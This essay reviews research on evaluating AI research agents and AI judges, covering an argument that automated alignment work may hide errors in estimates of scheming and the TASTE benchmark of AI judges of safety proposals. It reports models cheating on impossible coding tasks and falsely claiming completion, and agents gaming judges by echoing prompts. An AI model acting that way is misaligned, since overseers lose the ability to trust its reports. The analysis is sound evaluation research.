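Most of these problems recurred when the TabPFN task was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol, though this agent used too much of its budget early on instead of using too little. It was better at finding and using data that had shifted in the real world.

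Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own preferred answers. The agent had to submit a paper, which may have pushed it towards writing up a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team doubt that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research. The result is good evidence about two mid-2026 agents on two questions, but weak evidence about later models' abilities.

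It also shows why the AI reviewers' scores are hard to use. The reviewers never recommended accepting either of the agent's final papers, which agrees with the human verdict. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

*Into the Unknown* (2026) uses a compromise between a fixed metric and a full expert review. Ten scientists supplied 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. For each, they specified a direction for follow-up work and what a good result would have to achieve. This makes open research easier to grade, but the agents don't have to choose a direction themselves, which was one of the things the agents in the shadow evaluations did badly.

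### Errors that reviewers might not catch

In these studies, somebody who could recognise bad work looked closely enough to find it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, is about research where that may not be possible. Its argument has four steps:

1. Before deploying a new AI system, its developers need an overall safety assessment. This is an estimate of the chance that the system is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal.
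2. The estimate depends on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people systematically misjudge. One is deciding how much a safety test says about behaviour in real use. Another is combining many results that share the same assumptions.
3. Agents trained on human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss. Their mistakes may also be unlike human ones, and their arguments may become too hard for people to follow.
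4. In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes. In this case, the developers might learn of a mistake only after deploying a dangerous system.

The problem of shared assumptions can arise even if every individual result is correct. Suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50%, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the system is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds in favour of safety become $2^{10}$ to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten papers rely on one theory of how AI systems behave. Even after seeing the results, we think there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers tell us nothing. The chance of scheming is then

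$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 50\% \approx 5\%,$$

which is about 50 times higher. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would barely change it. Agents make this more likely because copies of one model share their training and blind spots, and they can produce papers much faster than anyone can check how the papers are related.

The weakest step is the claim that reviewers will miss the errors. The evidence from current systems is mostly about errors that people caught. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task 29% of the time. The four researchers acknowledge that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch and expect this to change as the tasks get harder. Their forecast is plausible, but errors that nobody has noticed can't appear in the evidence for or against it.

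One reply is to automate the well-measured problems first. Wen and colleagues point out that time spent on well-specified problems takes researchers away from vaguer questions that need human judgement. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation. It hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to evaluate work that is harder to measure. It also suggests that agents might make up for any lack of research taste by running a great many cheap experiments.

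The first part of this reply is convincing. If people still choose the metrics and interpret the results, agents can save them a lot of time without making the hardest judgements. The hope of moving on to vaguer problems is less convincing. To know whether a training method has taught agents to judge such work, someone has to be able to judge it independently, which is the original difficulty. The weak-to-strong methods have also not transferred easily from chat to code, and the step from code to research judgement is much bigger.

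To test this, the four researchers suggest giving agents problems that experts can check but non-experts can't, and measuring how well the non-experts supervise the agents. They also suggest having agents try to continue projects that people finished after the model's training data ended, much as in the shadow evaluations.

### Can a judged score go into a composite?

Some composite scores already include judgements by AI models. ARC-Bench, for instance, gives half of its weight to AI reviewers' ratings of each system's analysis. Whether this is sensible depends on how good the judges are, which *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured for proposals in AI safety research.

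Claude Opus 4.6 generated 135 proposals. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers per proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. A model has to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred.

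Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. In August 2026, the 19 models they tested scored between 41% and 60%, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest.

Even the 60% may be partly luck. With 92 pairs, the standard error of a guessing model's score is about 5.2 points. The best of 19 models that guessed independently would score about $50 + 1.84 \times 5.2 \approx 60\%$ on average, and somewhat less if their guesses were similar. However, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% in a version where it scored one proposal at a time. That suggests some real ability, although both versions used the same pairs.

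We can estimate what a 60% judge would be worth in a search. If the judge's scores and the researchers' scores both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of $\rho$, the judge picks the preferred proposal from a random pair with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

A rate of 60% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, and 77% to about 0.75. If an agent wrote 16 proposals and kept the one the judge scored highest, that score would be 1.77 standard deviations above average. The researchers would rate the same proposal only about $0.31 \times 1.77 = 0.55$ standard deviations above average, so most of its apparent lead would be false. The real figure is probably lower than 0.55, because the benchmark kept only pairs with a clear winner.

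The human judgements are often unreliable too. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers who compared two proposals for the same prompt agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for strongly confident choices after discussion, but only 65 of 353 comparisons met that standard. Most comparisons therefore gave no reliable human preference for a model to match. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and argued that neither they nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. If so, longer reviews might raise both figures.

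An agent could also exploit the judges' biases. Changing the order of two proposals shifted some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the original prompt, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same prompt, hiding the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points. An agent with a few hundred attempts would probably learn to echo the prompt, which would raise its score even if its ideas got no better.

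Measurable outcomes have their own problems as a substitute for human opinion. *TastyBench* asked models to predict which papers would gather citations fastest. The models did poorly, but the researchers suspect that citation speed is a bad measure of research quality.

An AI judge is more useful for questions it can answer from the files, such as whether the numbers in a paper match the logs. This check works better as a pass/fail requirement than as a weighted component, since good writing shouldn't make up for invented results. Ratings of novelty or importance are currently too unreliable to guide a search. An evaluator who includes them should report them separately, along with how often experts agree with the judge and with one another.
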